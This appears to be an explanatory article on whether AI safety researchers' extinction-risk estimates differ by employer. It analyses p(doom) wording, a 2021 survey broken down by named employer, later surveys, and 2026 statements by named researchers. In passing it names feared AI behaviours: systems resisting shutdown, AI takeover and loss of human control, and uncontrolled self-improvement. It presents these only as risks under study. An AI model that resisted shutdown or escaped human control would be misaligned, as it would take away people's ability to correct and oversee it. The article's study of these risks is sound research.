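# Sorting of optimists and pessimists across AI safety organizations

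## What does it mean for AI safety researchers to be sorted by belief?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, above all harm from which humanity could not recover. Its members work on technical problems, such as alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intended), and on law, policy and public advocacy. They disagree unusually widely about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control or prospects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, who puts it at effectively zero.

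A common view is that optimists, who see less risk from AI, join the safety teams of the companies that build the most capable AI, while pessimists work for independent nonprofits. If this is right, a newcomer who takes a job at either kind of organization hears a one-sided sample of opinion, and so does a journalist who interviews staff at only one kind.

### Who works on AI safety, and where

Frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. Their safety teams test models before release, train them to behave as intended and study how they work inside. Independent nonprofits do not train such models, but some, such as METR and Apollo Research, evaluate the companies' models for dangerous abilities. Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even when nobody can trust them, while the Machine Intelligence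 Research Institute (MIRI) and Pause AI campaign against the race to build more powerful systems. Universities have smaller groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Government bodies include the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. Funders, of which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is the best known, also employ researchers and pay for much of the work elsewhere.

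Nobody has a reliable headcount of AI safety workers. A September 2025 tally, based on team web pages and published research, found about 1,100 full-time workers, with some 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. About 110 of them, a tenth of the field, worked at frontier companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted roughly 373 people focused on AI safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to the summary *Safety's rounding error*. Replacing the tally's 110 with her figure raises the companies' share of the field to more than a quarter.

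Much of the gap probably comes from what counts as a safety job. The 2025 tally counts 25 people in safety jobs at OpenAI, and Olson's counts about 200. Alignment research, attacking a model to find its flaws, policing abusive users and writing policy are different jobs, and the people who do them may hold different views about extinction. Estimating the average opinion of "the field" therefore requires deciding which of them to include.

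### What a p(doom) figure refers to

The usual measure of pessimism is p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began as slang, and some people who give estimates dislike it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explained that "doom" is a catch-all covering people using AI to build biological weapons, systems that resist being shut down, and AI that improves itself faster than humans can follow. The event and time span vary with the question, so two people who agree about the future can give very different figures, as four wordings in circulation show.

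In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate as ">10% within the next decade". This is a very narrow definition of doom, because it counts only the death of all humans within ten years.

The organizers of a February 2026 summit for leaders in the field asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Disempowerment means that people survive but no longer control what happens to them. The question does not mention AI, so respondents could properly include other risks, such as nuclear war. Attendees also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One did not count any future in which human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were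 gone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the loosest wording. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He named no event or date, and his two figures leave no room for a middling outcome.

A survey of staff at several safety organizations used a philosopher's version of the question. Respondents estimated how likely it was that AI systems would not do what the people deploying them wanted, making the future "drastically less" valuable than it might have been. One respondent pointed out that this would include a future far better than the present if it could have been drastically better still.

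| Event | Deadline | Does permanent loss of control count if people survive? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills all humans | Ten years | No | AI |
| Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Yes | Any |
| Things go "really, really badly" | None | Unclear | AI |
| The future is worth drastically less than it could have been | None | Yes, for most people | AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted |

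If AI kills everyone within ten years, humanity will have gone extinct before 2100, so a consistent person must give the summit's question at least as high a probability as Hubinger's. The vaguer wordings can't be ranked this way because each respondent decides what they cover.

How much the wording matters is clearest when one person has answered several versions of the question. Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI and left in 2021 to found a nonprofit. In 2023 he gave a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, 22% that AI systems take over the world, and 11% that most humans die because of a takeover. Compared with Hubinger's "more than 10%", the 46% makes the nonprofit researcher look four times as worried as the company researcher. With the 11%, the difference disappears and may even reverse, since Hubinger was talking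 about the death of all humans rather than most. This comparison is still inexact, because the two statements are three years apart and describe different outcomes. But a careless choice of figures can produce the common picture of more worried nonprofit researchers from differences in wording alone.

Small changes in wording matter less, but they still matter. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and asked each of them one of three questions about extinction. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another estimated the chance of that outcome arising from human inability to control advanced AI. A third answered the first question with a 100-year limit. According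 to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the questions were assigned at random, so differences between the groups should come from wording and chance.

The median was 5% for the general question, 5% with the time limit and 10% for loss of control. The 10% is odd because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it should not be likelier than extinction from AI advances overall. Perhaps a concrete mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues treat the answers as broadly consistent, which is fair if the point is that the typical AI researcher gives extinction at least a 5% chance. But the difference between the questions matters when comparing employers, because people readily attribute a gap like the one between 5% and 10% to where someone works.

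The choice of event can change which group looks more pessimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel in mid-2026 forecast a much milder event than extinction, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave it 70%. In 2022, a separate group of superforecasters had given a median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts. Any test of sorting therefore has to ask people at different organizations the same question at about the same time.

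### Sorting and its three causes

Sorting is an uneven spread of beliefs over organizations, whatever produced it. It can arise in three ways, and they have different consequences.

Selection happens when people with certain beliefs apply to, or get hired by, certain organizations. For example, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, before he had a job in technology. By 2017 he was working on safety at OpenAI.

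Attrition happens when people with certain beliefs leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, quit OpenAI in 2024 and started a nonprofit that warns about AI. He told Fortune (2024) that people focused on safety at OpenAI were "increasingly marginalized". By June 2025, at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

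Influence occurs when colleagues or the employer change a person's belief after the person joins. A researcher might arrive with an estimate of 30% and lower it to 10% after two years among colleagues who think current methods are working.

Selection, attrition and influence are hard to tell apart from the outside. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that more senior employees at AI companies are generally more concerned, though this was his impression rather than a measurement. Selection could explain the pattern if the companies' earliest recruits were also their most worried. Attrition could explain it if worried junior staff leave before promotion less often than one might think, while unworried staff move to other work. Influence could also explain it, since senior staff see more of the unreleased models. Among AI researchers at large,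 Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to concern.

A departure can also change the average level of worry across a company without changing it on the safety teams. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years on research into how to train models. His exit made Anthropic's staff slightly less worried on average but did not change the average on its safety teams.

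People do not always say what they believe. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, public statements make people at the companies look more optimistic than they are, and some of the apparent sorting comes from differences in how openly people speak. Anonymous surveys reduce this problem, but the people who answer may not resemble those who do not.

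### Three claims, and what would count against them

The common picture combines three claims that could be true or false independently. The most familiar is that people with lower estimates of risk cluster at companies and people with higher ones at nonprofits. This would be false if safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave estimates as high as those from staff at METR, Redwood Research or MIRI when asked the same question in the same month. Hubinger and Marks already fit the claim poorly. So does Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026 while saying that superintelligence built without better alignment would probably end in a permanent loss of control.

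Alexander goes further and argues that experts with no company ties are just as concerned as those inside the companies. His main evidence is a 2024 round of the Grace survey, in which more than half of the 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. This is good evidence against his target, the theory that companies invented the fear to sell their products. It is weaker evidence about sorting within AI safety, because academics who present papers at AI conferences are a different population from the staff of safety nonprofits, who could still be far more pessimistic than either the academics or company staff.

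A broader claim is that sorting makes the view shared by most people in each organization unrepresentative of the field. This could be true even without a gap between companies and nonprofits, because companies may differ from one another, as Coxon thinks they do. He said that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas staff at Anthropic understand the risks well but feel locked in a race. An organization whose estimates had about the same median and spread as those of the whole field would count against the claim. If an organization's staff had estimates ranging evenly from 2% to 80%, it would have no consensus.

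Sorting widens the gaps between organizations more than it changes the field as a whole. When a worried researcher leaves a company for a nonprofit and keeps the same estimate of the risk, the company's average estimate falls and the nonprofit's usually rises, but the distribution across the whole field stays the same. Such moves raise the between-organization variance, the part of the field's total variance that comes from differences between organizations' averages, and lower the within-organization variance, the part that comes from differences among colleagues.

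This reasoning depends on people keeping their beliefs and staying in the field. If employers pull their staff toward a house view, the pooled distribution shifts too, and it shifts most when the largest employers have the strongest influence. Researchers who leave the field because they can't find a congenial employer take their estimates out of the pool. Entry also matters, since people who see almost no risk seldom take up AI safety. Evidence against the claim would have to come from asking the same researchers the same question as they change jobs or leave the field.

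## What do surveys show about risk estimates by employer?

Only one published survey, from May 2021, appears to give risk estimates by named employer. MIRI staff gave far higher estimates than anyone else who named an employer, while OpenAI staff gave estimates fairly close to those of staff at the universities and the funder in the sample. Later surveys reached more people but grouped them by occupation or not at all.

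### The one survey with named employers

In May 2021 a MIRI employee sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. The recipients worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) or the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people (about 38%) answered.

One of the two questions, the misalignment question, is the last in the table of wordings above. The other, the research question, was about the same loss of future value, but caused by too little technical safety research. The mean answer was about 30% for the research question and 40% for the misalignment question, and the medians were 20% and 30%. The misalignment question is closer to what most people mean by p(doom).

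Respondents could name their employer. The organizer published the individual answers in a spreadsheet without respondents' names, so anyone can calculate the figures for each organization. These are the answers to the misalignment question.

| Employer named | Answers | Mean | Median | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% | 66% to 98% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15% to 63% |
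| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 35% | 43% | 6% to 50% |
| FHI | 10 | 27% | 15% | 10% to 56% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 21% | 26% | 2% to 30% |
| DeepMind | 0 | | | |
| None | 16 | 45% | 35% | 3% to 95% |

One more person who named no employer gave a range, 10% to 90%, instead of a single figure.

Every respondent who named MIRI gave a higher risk estimate than every respondent who named another organization. Without MIRI, most of the apparent gap between employers disappears, and the remaining 22 people who named an employer averaged 27.8%. The 16 people at FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy averaged 30%, about ten points more than those at OpenAI. But the medians were almost the same, 26% at OpenAI and 25% at the other three. The means differ because half of those 16 people gave estimates above 30%, and nobody who named OpenAI did.

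Chance could easily produce a ten-point gap in groups this small. The gap's standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is about seven points. Occupation also affects the comparison. Five of the six OpenAI respondents did technical safety research, compared with only five of the 16 at the other three organizations, where many of the rest worked on governance or strategy. Among technical researchers alone, the mean was 20% at OpenAI and 37% at the others. That better fits the common view that company staff are less worried, but there were only five people in each group.

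The May 2021 survey is weak evidence about companies and nonprofits in general. MIRI was the only independent research nonprofit in the sample, since FHI and CHAI were university groups and Open Philanthropy was a funder. MIRI was already known as the most pessimistic organization in the field, so its large difference from OpenAI doesn't show where a typical nonprofit stood. The survey was not sent to Anthropic, METR, Apollo Research or Redwood Research, which had only just started or did not yet exist at the time.

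In 2017, after talking with a researcher outside MIRI, the survey's organizer estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the research question. In the 2021 survey, 11 of the 19 researchers who named one of those employers (58%) did so: all five at MIRI, three of seven at FHI, two of five at OpenAI and one of two at CHAI. Opinions may have changed in four years, as the organizer suggested, but one would also expect someone who worked at MIRI, the most worried organization in the field, to overestimate the share.

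Many respondents also warned that their estimates were unstable. One at FHI who answered 50% thought a narrower reading of the question would lower the figure to about 15%. A CHAI researcher who answered 63% thought a few more hours of reflection, or a different mood, could shift it by tens of points. Those shifts are larger than the gap between OpenAI and the organizations other than MIRI, but too small to close the gap between MIRI and everyone else.

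### Missing names and missing answers

Seventeen of the 44 respondents did not name an employer. Some had none and others preferred not to say, according to the survey's companion page, *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. Five of the 17 gave a risk estimate of 70% or more, while nobody who named an employer other than MIRI went above 63%.

The effect on the gap depends on who those five people were. If they worked at MIRI, MIRI's lead remains. They could also have been people who had recently left OpenAI, whom the organizer had invited as a separate group. In that case, the survey would have taken place while worried staff were leaving OpenAI, and the company's average would have excluded those who had already left.

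The third possibility, that some of them still worked at OpenAI and did not want colleagues to identify them, would weaken the result most. If the undeclared answer of 95% came from an OpenAI employee, the company's mean would rise from 21% to 31%, slightly above the 30% of the other three organizations. The gap between the companies and MIRI also looks wider than it is when worried company staff or unworried MIRI staff hide their employer, because the remaining answers make each group look more uniform.

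Non-response raises similar doubts, but it probably can't explain MIRI's result. Seventeen people at MIRI received the survey, and five of those who replied named it as their employer. For MIRI's true average to match the other organizations' 28%, the remaining 12 would have to average about 6%. Nothing else known about MIRI makes that plausible.

The survey has no reliable response rate for OpenAI. An employee posted it in a channel with 85 members and asked only those who worked on long-term AI questions to reply, so the number of intended recipients was a guess. DeepMind's absence is even harder to interpret, because either none of its staff answered or those who did left the employer field blank.

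People with high estimates also left more detailed comments than people with low estimates, which suggests that they found the exercise more worthwhile. If they were also more likely to reply, the overall average is too high. This would distort the gap between employers only if the effect was stronger at some organizations than at others. The organizer wondered whether colleagues at MIRI had been especially willing to help him. They made up 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, a difference of about one person.

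### Why a survey nine months earlier gave lower numbers

In August 2020 another team of researchers had sent a survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 of them replied (56%). Their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe due to AI had a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the mean was 12% and the median 5%. The overall estimates were much lower than those in the 2021 survey, even though the 2020 question was broader. It included catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI or by fighting a war that AI makes worse, which the 2021 question about misalignment left out.

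The 2020 and 2021 surveys reached different people. The 2020 survey went to some independent researchers and to staff at 12 organizations, including MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy but no frontier company. Many of the 12 were small groups that did not work mainly on advanced AI. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer in 2020 worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in 2021.

The mean risk estimate among 2021 respondents who named an employer would have been 29% instead of 37% if MIRI had made up as small a share of them as in the other survey. Changing the weight of one organization with a few dozen staff therefore shifts the field's apparent view by eight points. This could not happen if beliefs were spread evenly across employers, so the contrast between the two surveys is some evidence of sorting.

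MIRI's share does not explain the whole difference, because 29% is still above 23%, and the medians are even further apart. The question format may explain some of the rest. Respondents in 2021 could type in any number, while those in 2020 chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. The 2021 respondents may also have known that the organizer was a pessimist and adjusted their answers upward.

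Anonymity does not account for the difference between the 2020 and 2021 surveys, since both were anonymous. Earlier anonymous surveys also produced lower estimates than the 2021 survey. Some had suggested that the 2021 figures were high because anonymity lets people admit to worries they would play down in public, and it may still affect what company staff are willing to write.

Respondents also rated their confidence in their estimates of particular scenarios, from 0 for random guesses to 6 for the certainty one has about a fair die. The median rating was 2. Opinions this uncertain could change quickly after someone joins an organization whose members feel surer, but neither survey followed people over time to test this.

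### The 2026 survey of safety leaders

The most recent figures from specialists in these risks come from the February 2026 summit survey, whose question is in the table above. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers published. The organizers did not publish how many people received the survey, so the response rate can't be calculated.

The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more. The standard deviation was 24 percentage points. People who expected advanced AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak.

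The organizers published no breakdown by employer, so the survey shows how widely leaders disagree but not whether they disagree along organizational lines. In memos written for the summit, some attendees thought that alignment could be solved and that developers had largely fixed the worrying behaviour of recent models, while others thought that current models were already meaningfully misaligned. Without a breakdown, nobody can use the published data to check the common view that the first group works at the companies and the second at the nonprofits.

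The summit was for people who work on existential risk, and nobody gave a risk estimate below 5%. Critics dispute how much of the field the attendees represented. The results therefore don't show what AI researchers in general think, but larger surveys cover that group.

### Occupation matters more than sector

Surveys of the wider AI profession find that academics and industry staff give similar answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. It received 111 responses, about 10%. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and were not asked for a probability. They also described their work as AI safety, academic research or industry. Some statements were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that is better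 at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The average ratings for five of the nine statements were as follows.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
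| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff differed by at most 0.3 points on these statements. Safety researchers differed from both groups by at least 0.75 points, and by at least 1.7 points on whether people overstate the risks. Industry staff agreed least of the three groups that safety work slows progress and wastes time.

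The survey included very few safety researchers. The published shares of each occupation fit a total of 86 people better than 111, which would mean that eight were safety researchers. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Participants reported their type of work but not their employer, so a safety researcher at Anthropic and one at MIRI would probably both have ticked "AI safety", and the survey can't show whether they disagree.

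The survey includes one small test of influence. Participants rated the statements again after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed with any of the texts. This rules out only the idea that a single good argument sorts people into camps, since reading one article is a much weaker influence than spending two years among like-minded colleagues. Participants who knew the field's technical terms were more worried than those who didn't, but the survey can't show whether learning the terms caused the worry or the worry led them to learn the terms.

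Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a much larger survey, in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The team sorted 3,718 open-ended answers into topics by hand. Only 3% named existential risk, and the share was again about the same in academia and industry. The most common concern was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and job loss (7%).

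The 3% counts only researchers who named existential risk as their main worry, not everyone who believes in it. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fake news, which already exists. The share also depends on which topics are counted. Another 4% of answers concerned alignment and control, 2% advanced AI, 1.6% unspecified safety fears and 1% the loss of human agency. Some answers fell under more than one topic, so at most about 12% gave any of these as their main worry.

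O'Donovan (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, concludes that policymakers and researchers should work on the harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. A count of people's greatest worries can inform that judgement about priorities but can't settle it. The useful result for sorting is that working at a company rather than a university does not seem to go with a different main worry.

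AI researchers in industry and academia differ on some questions that affect companies' business. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which 25% of AI researchers in industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI sided with the public and were even more likely than the public to want permission from the original creators. The gap is small, but it appears on a question that affects employers' costs.

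### A divide between companies and universities

Interviews from 2025 seem to contradict this similarity. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited (14%). Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews focused narrowly on whether AI will take over AI research and then improve itself ever faster, a process its proponents call an intelligence explosion.

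Of the 25 researchers, 20 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those least concerned about the risk were mostly academics. Most of the frontier company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of current methods, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

These company researchers were optimistic about what AI will be able to do, and this made them more worried about the consequences. An academic who doubts that AI can automate research has less reason to fear it. If academics stand in for outsiders, the interviews contradict the common view that people inside the companies are less worried. But these academics mostly build AI or study its abilities, so they are poor stand-ins for the staff of safety nonprofits, only two of whom were interviewed.

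The difference from the London survey probably comes from who counts as industry. That survey covered researchers at all kinds of companies, most of whom do not train frontier models. The interviews singled out the frontier companies, where staff see the newest systems before anyone else.

Some participants attributed the divide to the influence of the workplace. Some company researchers said that they had watched progress overturn earlier objections, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. One academic said that a colleague who raised such scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Other participants pointed to selection, saying that firm believers in rapid progress tend to leave academia for the companies. Sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

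The participants also reported that their colleagues mostly shared their opinions. This is the closest any of these studies comes to direct evidence of an internal consensus, but it is second-hand, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. Field and colleagues also did not choose their participants at random. Ten came through personal contacts or referrals from earlier participants, though the interviewers asked for people who might disagree. Field and colleagues grouped the results by type of employer without naming companies, so the study would not show a difference between, say, Meta and Anthropic.

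### Support for slowing down

Surveys have also asked people what they want to happen. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the survey covered by Tech Brew in April 2025, four in ten respondents thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should.

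Researchers may have become more cautious in those 18 months, but the questions were worded too differently to measure the change. For example, a person can oppose the fastest possible pace without wanting to slow down from the present one.

Majority support for slowing down is also weak evidence about sorting. If company staff are a minority of the sample, most respondents can favor slowing down even when most company staff want to continue. Support for a pause depends on more than a person's risk estimate. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance might want to stop because they consider that an enormous risk, while someone who gives it 30% might prefer to continue because they believe a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Comparing employers by their staff's support for a pause could therefore make the less pessimistic staff look more pessimistic.

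### Who answers large surveys

Large samples reduce the role of chance but not the bias from people who do not reply. Grace and her colleagues sent their survey of AI researchers to about 20,000 people, and 2,778, or about 14%, answered. Scientific American spoke to some of those invited for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined because he thought many of the questions were asked from the perspective of people who already expected doom. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she seldom answers strangers who ask her for extra work.

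If many sceptics reacted as Dietterich did, the published estimates are too high. Mitchell's reason was unrelated to risk, although she suspected that it leaves junior researchers overrepresented. Katja Grace defended asking about extinction, arguing that at least one survey should. Her team also recruited from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, and researchers from the added venues gave similar answers to the rest. The choice of venue therefore matters little in surveys of AI researchers at large, but including one nonprofit can change the average considerably in surveys of the small safety field.

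When sceptics don't answer a survey, the average risk estimate rises for every type of employer. Nonresponse distorts the gap between companies and nonprofits only if the reasons for it differ between the two. Company staff may fear that their answers will leak and embarrass their employer, especially if their views are alarming, while nonprofit staff whose job is to warn about AI have a reason to reply. Both tendencies would make the gap look wider than it is. Unworried company staff, however, may find the question silly and skip it, which would raise the company average and narrow the gap. Coxon's account of executives who express their fears only in private suggests that worried company staff are more likely to stay silent than unworried ones, but this is one person's testimony, and no survey has measured either tendency.

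### What nobody has measured

No survey since 2021 appears to have published p(doom) by named organization. The studies that asked respondents for a probability lack data on their employers, and those that compared groups of researchers did not ask for one.

| Survey | Asked for a probability of catastrophe? | Published comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Yes | None |
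| Safety researchers, 2021 | Yes | Named employers |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | No | Type of work |
| Field and colleagues' interviews, 2025 | No | Type of employer |
| Karanam's account of the London survey | No | Academia and industry |
| Summit of safety leaders, 2026 | Yes | None by employer |

Repeating the 2021 survey with today's organizations would be a good start, but it would need far more respondents. If opinions at companies and nonprofits each varied as widely as those of the 2026 safety leaders, with a standard deviation of 24 points, a survey would need about 90 respondents on each side to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of ten points. For a gap of 20 points, it would need about 23 on each side. By the September 2025 tally, only about 110 people worked on safety at the frontier companies, so a ten-point gap would be hard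 to establish without answers from most of them. By Olson's count of 373, a smaller share would need to respond. The survey could also manage with somewhat fewer respondents if they made up most of a small group, because sampling error would be lower.

Comparing individual organizations is harder because many have only a handful of safety staff. If a survey published results for a team of five, the team's members could probably guess one another's answers. Staff who expect this may leave their employer blank, as 17 people did in 2021, or not respond at all. If the organizer pools all nonprofits to protect respondents, readers can't tell whether nonprofits in general are pessimistic or only an unusual one such as MIRI is.

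## Do safety researchers at AI companies now see less risk than those at nonprofits?

No recent survey compares safety researchers by employer, so the best evidence is what named researchers said publicly in 2025 and 2026. It mostly contradicts the common view that company researchers see less risk. Senior safety researchers at Anthropic described a real chance of human extinction, and the one who gave a number was about as worried as the head of Redwood Research, a nonprofit. The leaders of MIRI, another nonprofit, were far more pessimistic than any of them. Company researchers seem more hopeful than some nonprofit researchers that work on today's models can lead to a way of controlling much more capable ones.

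### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI before that. In a post on X explaining his resignation, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt".

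According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it operates under, though he did not claim it was fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone to develop such powerful systems. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about the future because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

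Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so some people thought the warning was advertising. Coxon's finances make this unlikely in his case. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he also criticized OpenAI, although he still held shares in it.

Two safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed him almost immediately. Evan Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" in the post that gave his estimate of more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. In a follow-up post reported by NDTV, he called the risk from current Claude models low. He feared superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves, and thought this was arriving faster than expected.

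Samuel Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority comes from a longer account he wrote in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, but continue because of commercial incentives and because they think less responsible developers would otherwise win the race. He added that current methods can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, but no method can robustly align them. "Insofar as there is a plan", it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they align their successors better than people can align today's models. He stays at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely.

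OpenAI staff also expressed concern. Julie Steele, who works on its safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). A few days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The best-known people who dismissed the warning worked outside the AI companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called it a "doom loop", and the AI researcher Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans.

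Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated resignation or mass statement from the frontier companies since 2023, a count that includes a July staff letter about slowing development. Nolan thought it was new for important employees staying at Anthropic to publicly agree with someone who was leaving.

### What the statements do to the common picture

Hubinger and Marks both lead company safety teams, and both described the risk as more than a remote possibility. They are strong evidence against the common view that people join these teams because they think the risk is small. But two people, especially from the same company, are too few to settle the weaker claim that company safety staff are less worried on average than nonprofit staff.

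Marks's remark about seniority does not settle the question either, because he was comparing employees of AI companies with one another. But if he is right, comparing a company's team leaders with a nonprofit's whole staff would make the company look too pessimistic, because team leaders would be more worried than the company's safety staff as a whole.

Outsiders disagree about how common such views are. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that many employees of frontier companies, though perhaps not a majority, agree with Coxon. This is an impression, but the newsletter's author considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he has no reason to exaggerate how many people disagree with him.

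Pessimism among Anthropic's safety staff also goes back further than September. Hubinger came to the company from MIRI, and a few years ago an online commenter recorded his p(doom) as 80%. His newer estimate of "more than 10%" is only a lower limit, and it is for a much narrower event than the older figure probably covered. It therefore doesn't show that working at Anthropic lowered his overall p(doom), which could still be 80%.

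### Estimates by named researchers

The table below lists public statements by people at AI companies and at nonprofits. Jakub Pachocki runs research rather than safety. Paul Christiano belongs to both groups because he heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026.

| Person | Organization | Estimate or view | Event | Time span | Date |
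|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 |
| Samuel Marks | Anthropic | No figure, but a real possibility | Extinction or something similarly bad | Next few years | September 2026 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | No figure, "increasingly looks solvable" | Aligning superintelligence | None | January 2026 |
| Julie Steele | OpenAI | No figure, wants a slowdown | None named | None | September 2026 |
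| Jakub Pachocki | OpenAI | No figure, urges extreme caution | AI increasingly drives its own development | Next few years | September 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI's foundation board and Alignment Research Center | 4% and 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year and three years | September 2026 |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | 35% | AI takeover | Ten years | 2026 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Redwood Research | 7%, given enough political will | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | None | Cited in 2026 |
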